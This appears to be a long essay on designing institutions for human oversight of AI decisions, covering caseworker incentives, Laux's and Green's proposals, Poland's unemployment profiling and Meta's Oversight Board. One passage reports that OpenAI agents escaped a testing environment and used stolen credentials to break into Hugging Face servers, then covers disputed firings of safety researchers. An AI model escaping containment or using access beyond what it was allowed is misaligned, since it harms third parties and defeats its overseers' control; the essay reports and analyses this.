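Time quotas raise c. Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes and the manager expects 50 files in a seven-hour day. A careful caseworker finishes only 35. If missing the target costs the caseworker the equivalent of another £8 a file, through a lost bonus or a bad appraisal, c rises to £10 and the auditor must recheck 40% of files. If the agency hires more auditors to do this, it is paying to offset the effect of its own quota.

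Setting m at 0.5 is also generous. An auditor who checks only outcomes will notice skimming only where the AI's recommendation was wrong. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, m cannot exceed 0.05, and the auditor must recheck at least 80% of files.

Even that figure is too optimistic, because careful caseworkers miss errors too. If they miss 40% of them, as in the previous section's example, an auditor who penalises every missed error will penalise careful caseworkers on 2% of rechecked files and skimmers on 5%. That difference of three percentage points saves careful caseworkers an average of £1.50 per rechecked file, which is less than the £2 that care costs, so careful review would not pay even if the auditor rechecked every file. The auditor therefore has to check how caseworkers reached their decisions, including which documents they opened and compared, or put known errors in the queue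 and see who catches them.

The model leaves out conscience. A caseworker who wants the cook to get the money will willingly put in some of the effort that being careful takes, and many presumably do. Inspection matters most for those who don't, and for the rest when they are tired at the end of the week.

### Boredom and the design of the job

Boredom also raises c, because paying attention takes more effort after hours of finding nothing. A more accurate AI makes the job more boring. A caseworker opens 20 files on average to find one error when 5% of recommendations are wrong, and 100 when 1% are wrong.

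Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, treat this as a problem of *work design*, the branch of psychology that studies how people's tasks, responsibilities and relationships at work affect them. They ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that called for judgment, such as working out where the AI tended to award points wrongly or making sure borderline answers got a fair grade.

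Participants wanted to know what their responsibilities were, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute something meaningful and discuss cases with other people. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to an existing model of good work called SMART, which stands for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. At the benefits agency, this might mean caseworkers spend part of the day handling claims themselves, choose which recommendations to examine closely, and can discuss a puzzling file with a colleague.

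The workshops were small and recorded what people experienced and wanted, so they cannot show that a more satisfying job leads overseers to catch more errors. It is still a reasonable guess, and the agency could test it by comparing hit rates before and after changing the job. The wish for clear responsibilities is probably the easiest to grant and to overlook. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, notes that new systems often arrive with changes in caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. A caseworker who has lost one job description and not yet received another may not know that checking the AI is now the main part of the work.

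### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

In the model, raising the penalty F from £50 to £500 seems to solve the agency's problem cheaply, because the auditor then need only recheck 0.8% of files. But people who face a severe penalty look for the choice that is easiest to defend, as well as becoming more careful.

Suppose a caseworker thinks a refusal is 60% likely to be wrong. Supervisors look closely at overrides and detect 40% of the mistaken ones, but they detect only 10% of mistaken confirmations. If the penalty for a detected mistake is £50, the expected penalty is £8 for overriding (0.4 × 0.4 × £50) and £3 for confirming (0.6 × 0.1 × £50). The caseworker will override the refusal if doing right by the claimant is worth more than £5 to them. If the penalty rises to £200, the difference grows to £20. A caseworker who would give up £10 to do right by the claimant will therefore override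 the refusal when the penalty is £50 but confirm it when the penalty is £200.

Uneven scrutiny causes this, and the higher penalty magnifies the effect. If supervisors also detected 40% of mistaken confirmations, confirming would cost £12 on average and overriding £8, and a higher penalty would push the caseworker towards overriding. Scrutiny can also be uneven in the opposite direction. Where missed errors make headlines and wrong overrides do not, a harsh penalty encourages caseworkers to overturn anything doubtful. As the previous section showed, wrong overrides can quickly outnumber the errors fixed.

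Fear of severe penalties will also lead caseworkers to hide mistakes that the agency could have learned from. And supervisors may hesitate to ruin a colleague over one file, so that carelessness goes unpunished and the threat loses its force. Frequent checks with modest consequences are probably better, which fits Sztompka's advice to hold severe measures in reserve.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

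In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Software scored 24 pieces of information about each person, most of them from an interview, and proposed a profile. The software used a simple scoring formula and was not AI in the current sense. But the clerks were in the position of first-degree overseers, because they could accept or change the proposed profile.

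Clerks rarely changed the software's proposal. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases, and *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) cites later research that puts the share below 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch, the main reason was that clerks had too little time to think each case through, but they also worried about trouble with their supervisors if somebody later challenged a decision. The procedure also favored accepting the proposal, because clerks had to give reasons only when they departed from it.

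A low override rate does not prove neglect, since a good system would need few corrections. But in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The official rate also misses cases where clerks changed a profile without overriding it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that clerks sometimes adjusted the answers they entered to get a different result. A clerk who was afraid of questions had good reason to prefer this method because it left no override to explain, but it also left no record that could show others the formula was wrong.

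In HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas writes that many clerks treated the computer's profile as final, while others used it as one part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

Secrecy hindered the clerks too, along with fear and lack of time. The Ministry of Labour did not disclose the formula, which it had tuned to put 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, partly for economic reasons. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. A clerk could see that a profile did not suit someone, but could not tell whether the software had made a mistake or was working as the ministry intended. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same clerks, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped their oversight, and argued that earlier research had focused too much on the limits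 of human cognition.

People outside the job centres, who had no say in individual cases, ended a scheme that clerks had mostly left alone. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court and was then able to publish the interview questions and scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the scheme in 2018 on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the tool could use. The government abolished profiling in 2019. Ending the scheme took these outsiders five years, and a better-drafted statute might have saved it.

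### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, helps explain the Polish clerks' fear of repercussions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over an accident can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an indicator light led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was still open, yet they received much of the blame.

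The benefits agency could easily create a moral crumple zone by giving caseworkers eight minutes a file, hiding the payslip behind three menus, and printing the caseworkers' names on the refusals. The caseworkers would then take the blame for wrong refusals without the power, knowledge and self-control that Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. The manager who set the quota and the developer who built the software would also have less reason to prevent wrong refusals, because the blame would fall on the caseworkers.

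Elish's idea does not excuse every overseer. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Both deserve some blame, because the driver looked away and Uber had assigned a job that few people could do attentively for long.

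If the agency wants to hold caseworkers responsible for refusals, it owes them authority, time and protection. Authority means that an override takes effect without a supervisor's consent, and that somebody must respond when a caseworker repeatedly reports the same fault. Time means a quota based on how long a careful review takes, which in the earlier example is 35 files a day, not 50. Protection means that a caseworker who records a sensible reason for an override does not suffer if it turns out to be wrong, and that anyone who investigates a mistake judges the caseworker by what the file showed on the day of the decision.

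Protection needs limits, because complete immunity would reduce F to zero and remove the incentive to be careful. Somebody therefore has to distinguish honest mistakes from carelessness. The manager who set the quota should not make that judgment, because finding the overseer careless would clear the manager of blame.

### Can people who oversee from inside speak to outsiders?

Loyalty and dependence are hardest to separate when the overseer works for the organisation under review. Loyalty need not be corrupt, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were open about putting their company first. Rotating auditors may keep them from becoming attached to the organisation, but it does little for permanent staff, who rely on their employer for both salary and access to information. These staff are often the first to see a problem, so the public depends on their being able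 to talk to someone outside the organisation.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has become a test of what would make an overseer look away. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). About a month later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

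OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October the company added that the policies were clear and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not disclose specifics or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

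The researchers reject this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company had given Wang this access for recruiting, that she asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he did so in discussion with board members and executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests. They also deny leaking information to the press.

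The accounts conflict most directly over how clear the rules were. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The letter says the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was still developing its policies during it. If a written rule already forbade what the three did, dismissing them could be ordinary discipline. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for such rules, since an employee who decides alone what outsiders may see could expose security weaknesses or other people's private messages. If the rules were still changing, the researchers could not have known exactly what was forbidden. The company's silence on specifics fits either account, since employers often keep personnel matters confidential.

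The researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because colleagues know that three people who worked on safety, two of them on the METR investigation, lost their jobs, but not exactly what they did wrong. Someone deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question must weigh the chance that the company will treat the answer as a violation and end their career. When the line is unclear, cautious people will assume that the chance is high and say less than the rules allow. Koch (2026) goes further in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and argues that the firings expose the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the argument is strongest if the researchers' account is true.

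The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access. Written rules would help whichever account is true, because they would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who follow the rules. They would not settle what happened in this case, but someone independent of both sides could read the investigation file and tell staff whether each rule was written down before the conduct it covered, without publishing anything confidential.

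## How can the conditions be turned into design principles?

Rules that protect staff who speak to outsiders remove one reason for an overseer to ignore problems. The benefits agency also has to deal with missed errors, tight quotas, friendly auditors and appeals that few claimants use. Laux proposes six principles for designing oversight, all based on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated and that the institution must be able to cope if they are.

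### Four areas of concern

Laux starts from two problems. Overseers may lack the competence to judge an AI system's outputs, or they may have the wrong incentives, such as too little time or a wish to please a client. Either problem can affect first-degree or second-degree overseers, which makes four areas of concern. He labels them A to D. The examples here come from the benefits agency:

| | First-degree overseers | Second-degree overseers |
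|---|---|---|
| **Lack of competence** | A: A caseworker does not notice that the AI counted the school cook's wages twice | B: An auditor lacks the statistical training to see that one group receives more wrong refusals |
| **Wrong incentives** | C: A caseworker notices the double entry but confirms the refusal to meet a quota | D: An auditor softens a report to win the next contract |

The distinction matters because the right remedy for a wrong refusal can depend on its cause. Training won't help if the caseworker saw the double entry and ignored it, and a bonus for accuracy will do little if the caseworker couldn't see it.

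Laux then condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for human oversight. He does not match them one by one, but most of the links are easy to see. Legitimacy becomes justification, and elections become periodical mandates. Courts, litigation, due process and civic rights seem to have merged into justiciability and accountability. "Universalism and fairness" has no obvious counterpart, which is unfortunate because equal treatment is one of the main things claimants want from an overseer.

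### Justification

This principle responds to the suspicion that people in authority may have no right to it. Laux concentrates on one part of this suspicion, that officials may lack the professional competence their role requires. He supports Green's proposal that public bodies justify an algorithm in writing and support the planned oversight with evidence, from experiments if necessary. The principle addresses all four areas because the evidence should cover both overseers' skill and how incentives affect them.

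Before its AI recommended any refusals, the agency would have to publish its reasons for using the system, the errors it expects caseworkers to catch, and how many they caught in trials under the real quota. It would also need separate evidence about auditors. Laux points out that a doctor who works with a medical AI must know medicine and how to use the system, whereas someone auditing that AI may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

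A written justification can fail by being too precise. Most people agree that oversight should prevent deaths and injuries, but they disagree about what counts as a fair decision, and Laux warns against "illusions of normative certainty". If the agency reported that its reviews were 97% fair, the figure would depend on a definition of fairness that claimants might reject. Timing also matters, because an agency that writes its justification after signing a contract for the software will probably defend the purchase.

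### Periodical mandates

Democracies hold elections because rulers may not give up power voluntarily. Auditors may also go too far to keep their jobs. Laux notes that AI developers will be able to select their own auditors, who may then go easy on a client in the hope of repeat work, so he proposes rotating them. He applies the principle only to the incentives of second-degree overseers (area D).

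The agency might appoint its outside auditor for a single five-year term. The ban on renewal probably matters more than the length of the term, since an auditor hoping for renewal has a reason to please the agency. Even a single term would fail if the auditor hoped to sell the agency consulting services afterwards, or if three firms did all the audits in the country and passed clients among themselves. The agency would therefore need to bar its auditor from other contracts for some years, and preferably let someone else choose the successor.

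### Collective decisions

One reason to have groups make decisions is that several people are harder to corrupt than one. Laux adds a more positive reason, that people with different experience and ways of solving problems may cancel out each other's biases. The principle therefore addresses all four areas, though he is unsure how much it improves competence.

For example, the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems. Laux finds no stated reason for choosing two, and suggests that the rule could be a precaution against bad incentives. Drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, he argues that if the aim were greater competence, the law should require a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgments.

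Whether he is right depends on what happens when the two disagree. In the earlier example, 500 of the AI's 10,000 recommendations were wrong, and each reviewer missed 40% of those and wrongly rejected 4% of the correct ones. Suppose the reviewers judge independently.

| What it takes to reject a recommendation | Wrong ones missed | Right ones rejected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% (500) | 0% (0) | 500 |
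| One reviewer rejects it | 40% (200) | 4% (380) | 580 |
| Either of two reviewers rejects it | 16% (80) | 7.8% (745) | 825 |
| Both of two reviewers reject it | 64% (320) | 0.2% (15) | 335 |
| At least two of three reviewers reject it | 35% (176) | 0.5% (44) | 220 |

When either of two can reject, an error survives only if both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. A right recommendation survives only if both accept it, which happens 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.2% of the time. With three reviewers, the chance that at least two catch an error is

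0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

so the majority misses about 35%.

If both reviewers must agree to reject a recommendation, the pair leaves only 335 errors, which is better than one reviewer or none. If either can reject it alone, they leave more errors than the AI would on its own. This second rule can also work if each reviewer waits for stronger evidence. Two reviewers with the same ability to tell right from wrong, but cautious enough that each catches only 25% of errors and wrongly rejects about 0.4% of right recommendations, would leave about 350 errors. A single reviewer with the best possible threshold would leave about 404. A sensible rule for disagreements can therefore make two reviewers more accurate than one, so Laux's remark is too strong, although he is right that two people who disagree have no majority.

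Adding a third reviewer improves the results further, and that reviewer needs to read only the files on which the first two disagree. The outcome would be the same as a majority vote of three reviewers on every file. The first two would disagree on about 970 files, so the agency would pay for roughly 21,000 reviews instead of 30,000.

The rule that leaves the fewest errors may not do the least harm. If a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrong rejection, letting either of two people reject does the least harm of any rule in the table. A mistaken identification that leads to an arrest could be that harmful. Under the AI Act's rule, either person can block an identification by refusing to confirm it, so the rule may have been meant to improve accuracy after all.

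These figures assume that reviewers judge independently, but colleagues often share a bias. Suppose that all reviewers reach the same judgment on a random half of the files and judge the other half independently. A majority of three then misses about 38% of errors and rejects 2.2% of right recommendations, which leaves 400 errors in total instead of 220. Two reviewers who must both agree to reject leave about 458 instead of 335. When either of two can reject, the total falls from 825 to about 702, but only because the two often wrongly reject the same right recommendations. The share of errors they miss rises from 16% to 28%.

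If all reviewers agreed on every file, each rule would leave 580 errors, the same number as a single reviewer, but would take two or three times as much reviewing work. The majority of three would do worse than no review if its members thought alike on more than about 78% of files.

Reviewers may think alike because they had the same training or because their screens all leave out the same payment. They may also copy one another. Laux mentions cascades, in which members of a group follow those who spoke before them, and groups that amplify their members' errors. The agency should therefore hide the first caseworker's decision from the second. It should also check that reviewers stay careful when they know colleagues will read the same file, because if each reviewer misses more than half of the errors, a majority vote will miss more than a single reviewer would.

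### Limited competence of institutions

"Competence" in the name of this principle means legal powers, not skill. The principle addresses Sztompka's worry that institutions tend to expand. Laux expects institutions with technical knowledge to gain power over AI, because others will defer to the one that seems to understand the technology best.

Suppose the agency's audit office is the only body that understands the software. The appeals body starts asking the audit office for its opinion on individual refusals, and the regulator relies on its reports. Within a few years, one small team may be deciding how the system works, whether it works well and who deserves compensation, although no law gave it that role.

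Laux would address this by setting up several second-degree bodies with comparable technical skill, so that they can check one another. This mainly addresses the incentives of second-degree overseers, but it may also make them more competent if they compete on skill. He suggests that a market might work and points to the rivalry between Airbus, which built flight systems that can override the pilot, and Boeing, which let the pilot override the system.

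Airlines suffer if the aircraft they buy crash, but an audited agency may prefer a lenient auditor, which weakens the comparison. Competition would improve auditors only if they were chosen by someone who loses from bad oversight, such as a regulator acting with claimants' organisations. At the agency, applying the principle would let the audit office open any file but not decide appeals, and would give the appeals body its own technical adviser. The risk is that each body would assume another had done the checking.

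### Justiciability and accountability

People and institutions may neglect their obligations if nobody can bring a case against them. This principle covers complaints to a regulator, appeals, court cases and perhaps liability for overseers who fail through intent or negligence. Laux observes that doctors already face negligence and malpractice claims. He expects the principle to improve the competence and incentives of both first-degree and second-degree overseers.

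At the agency, claimants would need a way to challenge the review as well as the refusal. If a caseworker took nine seconds to confirm the refusal of the school cook's claim, the cook should be able to object to the review even before anyone has settled what the cook earned. For that, the cook would have to know how long the review took and which documents the caseworker opened. Laux notes that people can't hold overseers to account without information about how oversight works.

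The principle fails if few claimants can afford to use it, or if harsh personal liability makes caseworkers defensive. The legal rules can also have gaps. Laux found that a 2022 proposal for EU rules on AI liability appeared not to apply when a human overseer stood between the AI's output and the damage. Under such a rule, an organisation could protect itself from claims by employing someone to approve every output.

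### Transparency

The transparency principle responds to the suspicion that people in power will hide or distort information. Laux asks how open the oversight itself should be, whereas debates about transparency usually concern the AI system. Deployers should disclose, in a form ordinary people can understand, whether human involvement is real, how overseers do their work and how they performed in tests. He thinks the principle would help in all four areas.

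Deployers should also disclose whether overseers use AI and, if so, what data and methods it relies on. A caseworker might ask a language model to summarise a long file before judging the recommendation. If the summary leaves out the same disability payment that the first system overlooked, the human review is much less independent than it appears.

A deployer can comply with all this and still tell people very little. A 200-page report with one average accuracy figure would not help a claimant with an irregular income. One page from the agency might be enough if it gave the share of known errors that caseworkers caught for each type of claim and explained how to get a file reopened.

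### What Laux expects the principles to do

Laux summarises the likely effects in a table, where he calls the first principle "legitimacy" instead of "justification". The version below replaces his plus and minus signs with words and uses "uncertain" for the effects he has serious doubts about.

| Principle | A: competence, first-degree | B: competence, second-degree | C: incentives, first-degree | D: incentives, second-degree |
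|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Periodical mandates | Not applicable | Worse, uncertain | Not applicable | Better |
| Collective decisions | Better, uncertain | Better, uncertain | Better | Better |
| Limited competence of institutions | Not applicable | Better, uncertain | Not applicable | Better |
| Justiciability and accountability | Better | Better | Better | Better |
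| Transparency | Better | Better | Better | Better |

He expects all ten effects on incentives to be positive and marks none as uncertain. Of the ten effects on competence, he marks four as uncertain, including the one he expects to be negative. The proposal is therefore stronger on incentives than on competence.

The table lists expected effects rather than measured ones, and it gives only their direction, so a designer can't use it to decide whether £100,000 would do more good if spent on rotating auditors or on appeals. Some entries also look too confident. Accountability can discourage overrides when scrutiny is uneven, and publishing results can tempt an agency to improve whatever it has to report and neglect the rest. The effects of both on first-degree incentives should be marked "uncertain".

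### Where the principles conflict

Rotation can reduce expertise. Laux recommends combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Longer terms reduce the loss. If an auditor needs a year to learn the agency's system, learning takes up half of a two-year term but only a sixth of a six-year term. If the agency had three auditors on six-year terms and replaced one every two years, at least two would always have more than a year's experience.

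Expertise also conflicts with limits on power. Laux acknowledges that it is hard to justify moving decisions from a skilled institution to a less skilled one. The agency can partly avoid this conflict by having one body find faults and another decide what to do about them. Its audit office could keep full access to the files, while the regulator decided whether a fault was serious enough to suspend the AI.

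Openness can also make checks easier to manipulate, a conflict that Laux does not discuss. If the auditor announces which week's files it will examine, caseworkers can check that week's files carefully and skim the rest. The same problem arises if they can recognise *seeded errors*, known mistakes that the auditor has placed among real cases. In both cases, the published results would overstate the quality of everyday work. An auditor can usually avoid this by announcing the method and the number of checks in advance, publishing the results, and keeping the choice of files secret until the checks are over.

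### How a designer might choose

Laux thinks these trade-offs are unavoidable and require value judgments. He does take another useful question from Elster, which is whether the design should only remove obstacles to good decisions or try to produce good decisions directly. The agency can lower an impossible quota without settling what a fair benefits decision is, but it has to settle that before it sets up a panel to make decisions fairer. So when people disagree about the standard for good decisions, it makes sense to begin by removing obstacles.

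A designer also needs to know what causes the failures. The agency could mix files with missed errors among sound ones and have caseworkers review them again without a time limit. If caseworkers catch most of the errors, the cause was probably time or incentives, and the agency should look at its quota before it hires a third reviewer. If they still miss the errors, they need training or better information. The result would be rough, since people are more careful when they know they are being tested, but the test costs little compared with a new audit office.

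After that, the designer can compare the harm from missed errors with the harm from wrong rejections, choose a rule for group decisions, and check for side effects on the other principles. Some improvements involve no trade-off. For example, telling claimants truthfully whether a person opened their file does not reduce anyone's expertise.

### Rival lists and later uses

The six principles would often reveal that overseers are incompetent without making them more competent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out five principles that deal more directly with what an overseer needs. Overseers should know that they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and not face speed targets that make overriding it harmful to their careers. When they decide, they should see the system's confidence, the factors behind its output and its limits.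 Someone should also review the cases where overseers agreed with the system as well as those where they disagreed.

That last requirement would have affected Poland's job centre clerks, who had to give reasons only when they departed from the software's proposal. But none of the five principles deals with an auditor who depends on the client or an oversight body that accumulates power. The agency could sensibly use this list to design the caseworker's job and Laux's list to design the institutions around it.

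Others have adopted the idea of built-in distrust without testing it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites Laux for the idea of structured distrust throughout an AI system's life, within a wider argument that good regulation supports innovation. Paaßen and colleagues instead locate useful distrust in people's attitudes to a particular use of AI. The two approaches depend on each other to some extent, because an appeals body is useful only if some claimants doubt their refusals enough to appeal.

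Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes seven principles for institutions that govern groups of AI agents. Several, such as accountable authority and the division of functions, resemble Laux's principles, but Laux's do not include institutional adaptation. An agency whose software changes every few months would need to revise its checks too. Törnberg also proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different institutional rules. Human overseers are harder to match, but similar experiments could test some of the expectations in Laux's table.

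### Can a company bind itself?

Laux wrote mainly for public institutions, though he thinks the principles can be relevant to companies. He cites an argument that private organisations also owe a justification to the people affected by their automated decisions. But a company usually sets up its own checks and can stop paying for them. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms, is a good test because it has many of the features Laux recommends.

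The members of Meta's Oversight Board come from different professions and cultures, and decide cases in panels of five. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, says that members serve fixed terms and the Board has its own leadership. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already committed. Meta must follow the Board's decisions about individual posts and respond publicly to its wider recommendations, which aren't binding.

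The Board has changed how Meta's systems work. In the Colombian case, human reviewers had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed each copy that people posted. Besides restoring the post, the Board urged Meta to re-examine banked content when many users won appeals against its removal. Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced a way to detect spikes in successful appeals. An appeals body can directly correct only past decisions, but in this case it also affected future ones.

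It is harder to say how much the Board has achieved overall. According to its five-year review, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a similar figure, 74%, but includes recommendations on which Meta had only made progress. The Board requires proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented, which is better than taking the company's word for it, but the percentage counts a minor wording change the same as a change to an algorithm.

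The Board also reports that after Meta agreed to allow posts containing an Iranian protest slogan, the number of these posts rose by 29% on the Instagram accounts it measured. This is good evidence that a recommendation had an effect, but not that Meta's moderators now make fewer mistakes. The Board, which decides cases in panels of five, can also hear very few of the appeals users make. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals about posts removed under its rules on hateful conduct. Most users therefore depend on the changes the Board persuades Meta to make.

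The weakest point is the Oversight Board's funding. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that. In May 2026, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the Board's work through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the amount at $13 million, less than half of one year's funding under an earlier commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years (Quartz, 2026).

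The trust protects the Board's independence only until the money runs out. Members who want the Board to exist in 2029 have a reason to avoid annoying Meta, much like an auditor who hopes for another contract. Fixed terms do not solve this, because the Board needs new funding even if its members do not need reappointment. Laux's six principles do not include a rule about who pays for oversight.

The Board has so far continued to criticise Meta in public. In June 2026 it raised concerns about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In October it criticised a series of moderation failures affecting political accounts in the United States and Brazil, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). This counts against the idea that the funding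 cuts have silenced the Board, although outsiders can't know what it might have said with secure funding.

Access and reporting also depend partly on Meta. The Board says it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. Meta says it and the Board agreed to report on recommendations twice a year instead of quarterly, partly because of limited resources. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, nevertheless describes the Board as an industry-leading model that other platforms and regulators increasingly look to. According to the Board's review, no other platform has taken a similar step.

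Other companies could therefore copy the panels, fixed terms and published decisions, but they would need a different way to pay for them. One option is an endowment whose returns cover the annual costs. At a 4% annual return, a body that costs $30 million a year would need $750 million at the start. A levy on all large platforms would need less money up front and would prevent any one of them from ending the arrangement, but a legislature would have to impose it.

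## How can an oversight arrangement be shown to work?

A benefits agency could follow all six of Laux's principles and still employ caseworkers who miss most of the AI's mistakes. It can only find out by measuring how they perform. Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found none that required agencies to test how people and algorithms work together before they start using the algorithm.

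Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made without human involvement. Another 14 emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human input to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, although most of the research Green reviewed suggests that they can't do so reliably.

### Green's burden of proof

Green would make the agency justify an algorithm in a written report before adopting it. The report must first show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Uses that violate fundamental rights fail this test, however good the oversight is. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm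 is trustworthy, it can do most of the decision-making. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

The report must also include experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Researchers would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on laypeople to see where oversight fails and try out remedies. They would then test the best remedies on practitioners. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that the algorithm improves human decisions and that people can do the oversight expected of them. It would also need a plan for monitoring oversight afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

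Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine made a similar proposal for the EU's AI Act when the law was still a draft. The piece called for assessments of high-risk systems to include randomised trials of oversight, and for a system to be kept out of use if it showed biases that overseers could not prevent.

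### Cost, realism and fairness

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why it is difficult to test human oversight. Experiments need money, time and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. One study is often not enough, and its results may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance whether to do so after each software update or change of staff.

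Large deployers can run such a trial more easily than small ones. At the 35 careful reviews a day assumed earlier, 1,000 files would take one caseworker about 29 working days. A national agency can spare that time, but a town council with 2,000 claims a year probably can't. Councils that use the same software could share a trial if their caseworkers have similar training and workloads. Testing is harder still for AI agents that carry out many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all their possible failures in advance, and that thorough testing costs more than most deployers can afford.

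According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. This could bias the results in either direction, since caseworkers who know they are in a trial may take extra care, while laypeople with nothing at stake may take less. In a trial with practitioners, failure is therefore more informative than success, because caseworkers who miss most errors while taking extra care are unlikely to do better in their ordinary work.

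The lack of an agreed benchmark for fairness is harder to deal with. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all be satisfied at once. For example, the AI might wrongly refuse 10% of claimants with poor English and 5% of other claimants, while caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in both groups. The catch rate is equal, but 4% of the first group and 2% of the second are still wrongly refused. A trial can measure both the catch rate and the rate of wrong refusals that remain, but it can't determine which should be equal across groups. This is a good reason for Green's public approval stage, where elected representatives could choose the standard before anyone sees the results.

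### Deciding what to test

The benefits agency should begin by listing the errors that matter and how much harm each one does. It might list wrong refusals, wrong approvals and wrong amounts, and count a wrong refusal as twice as harmful as a wrong approval. Courts and legislators often skip this step. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that judges should use risk scores but, on Green's reading, only if the scores did not change their decisions. No experiment could show whether a judge had followed that instruction well.

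The agency should also write down a pass mark before the trial, so that it can't lower the standard once it has seen the results. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation could defend any form of oversight as the best possible. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to document the criteria for testing, the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance.

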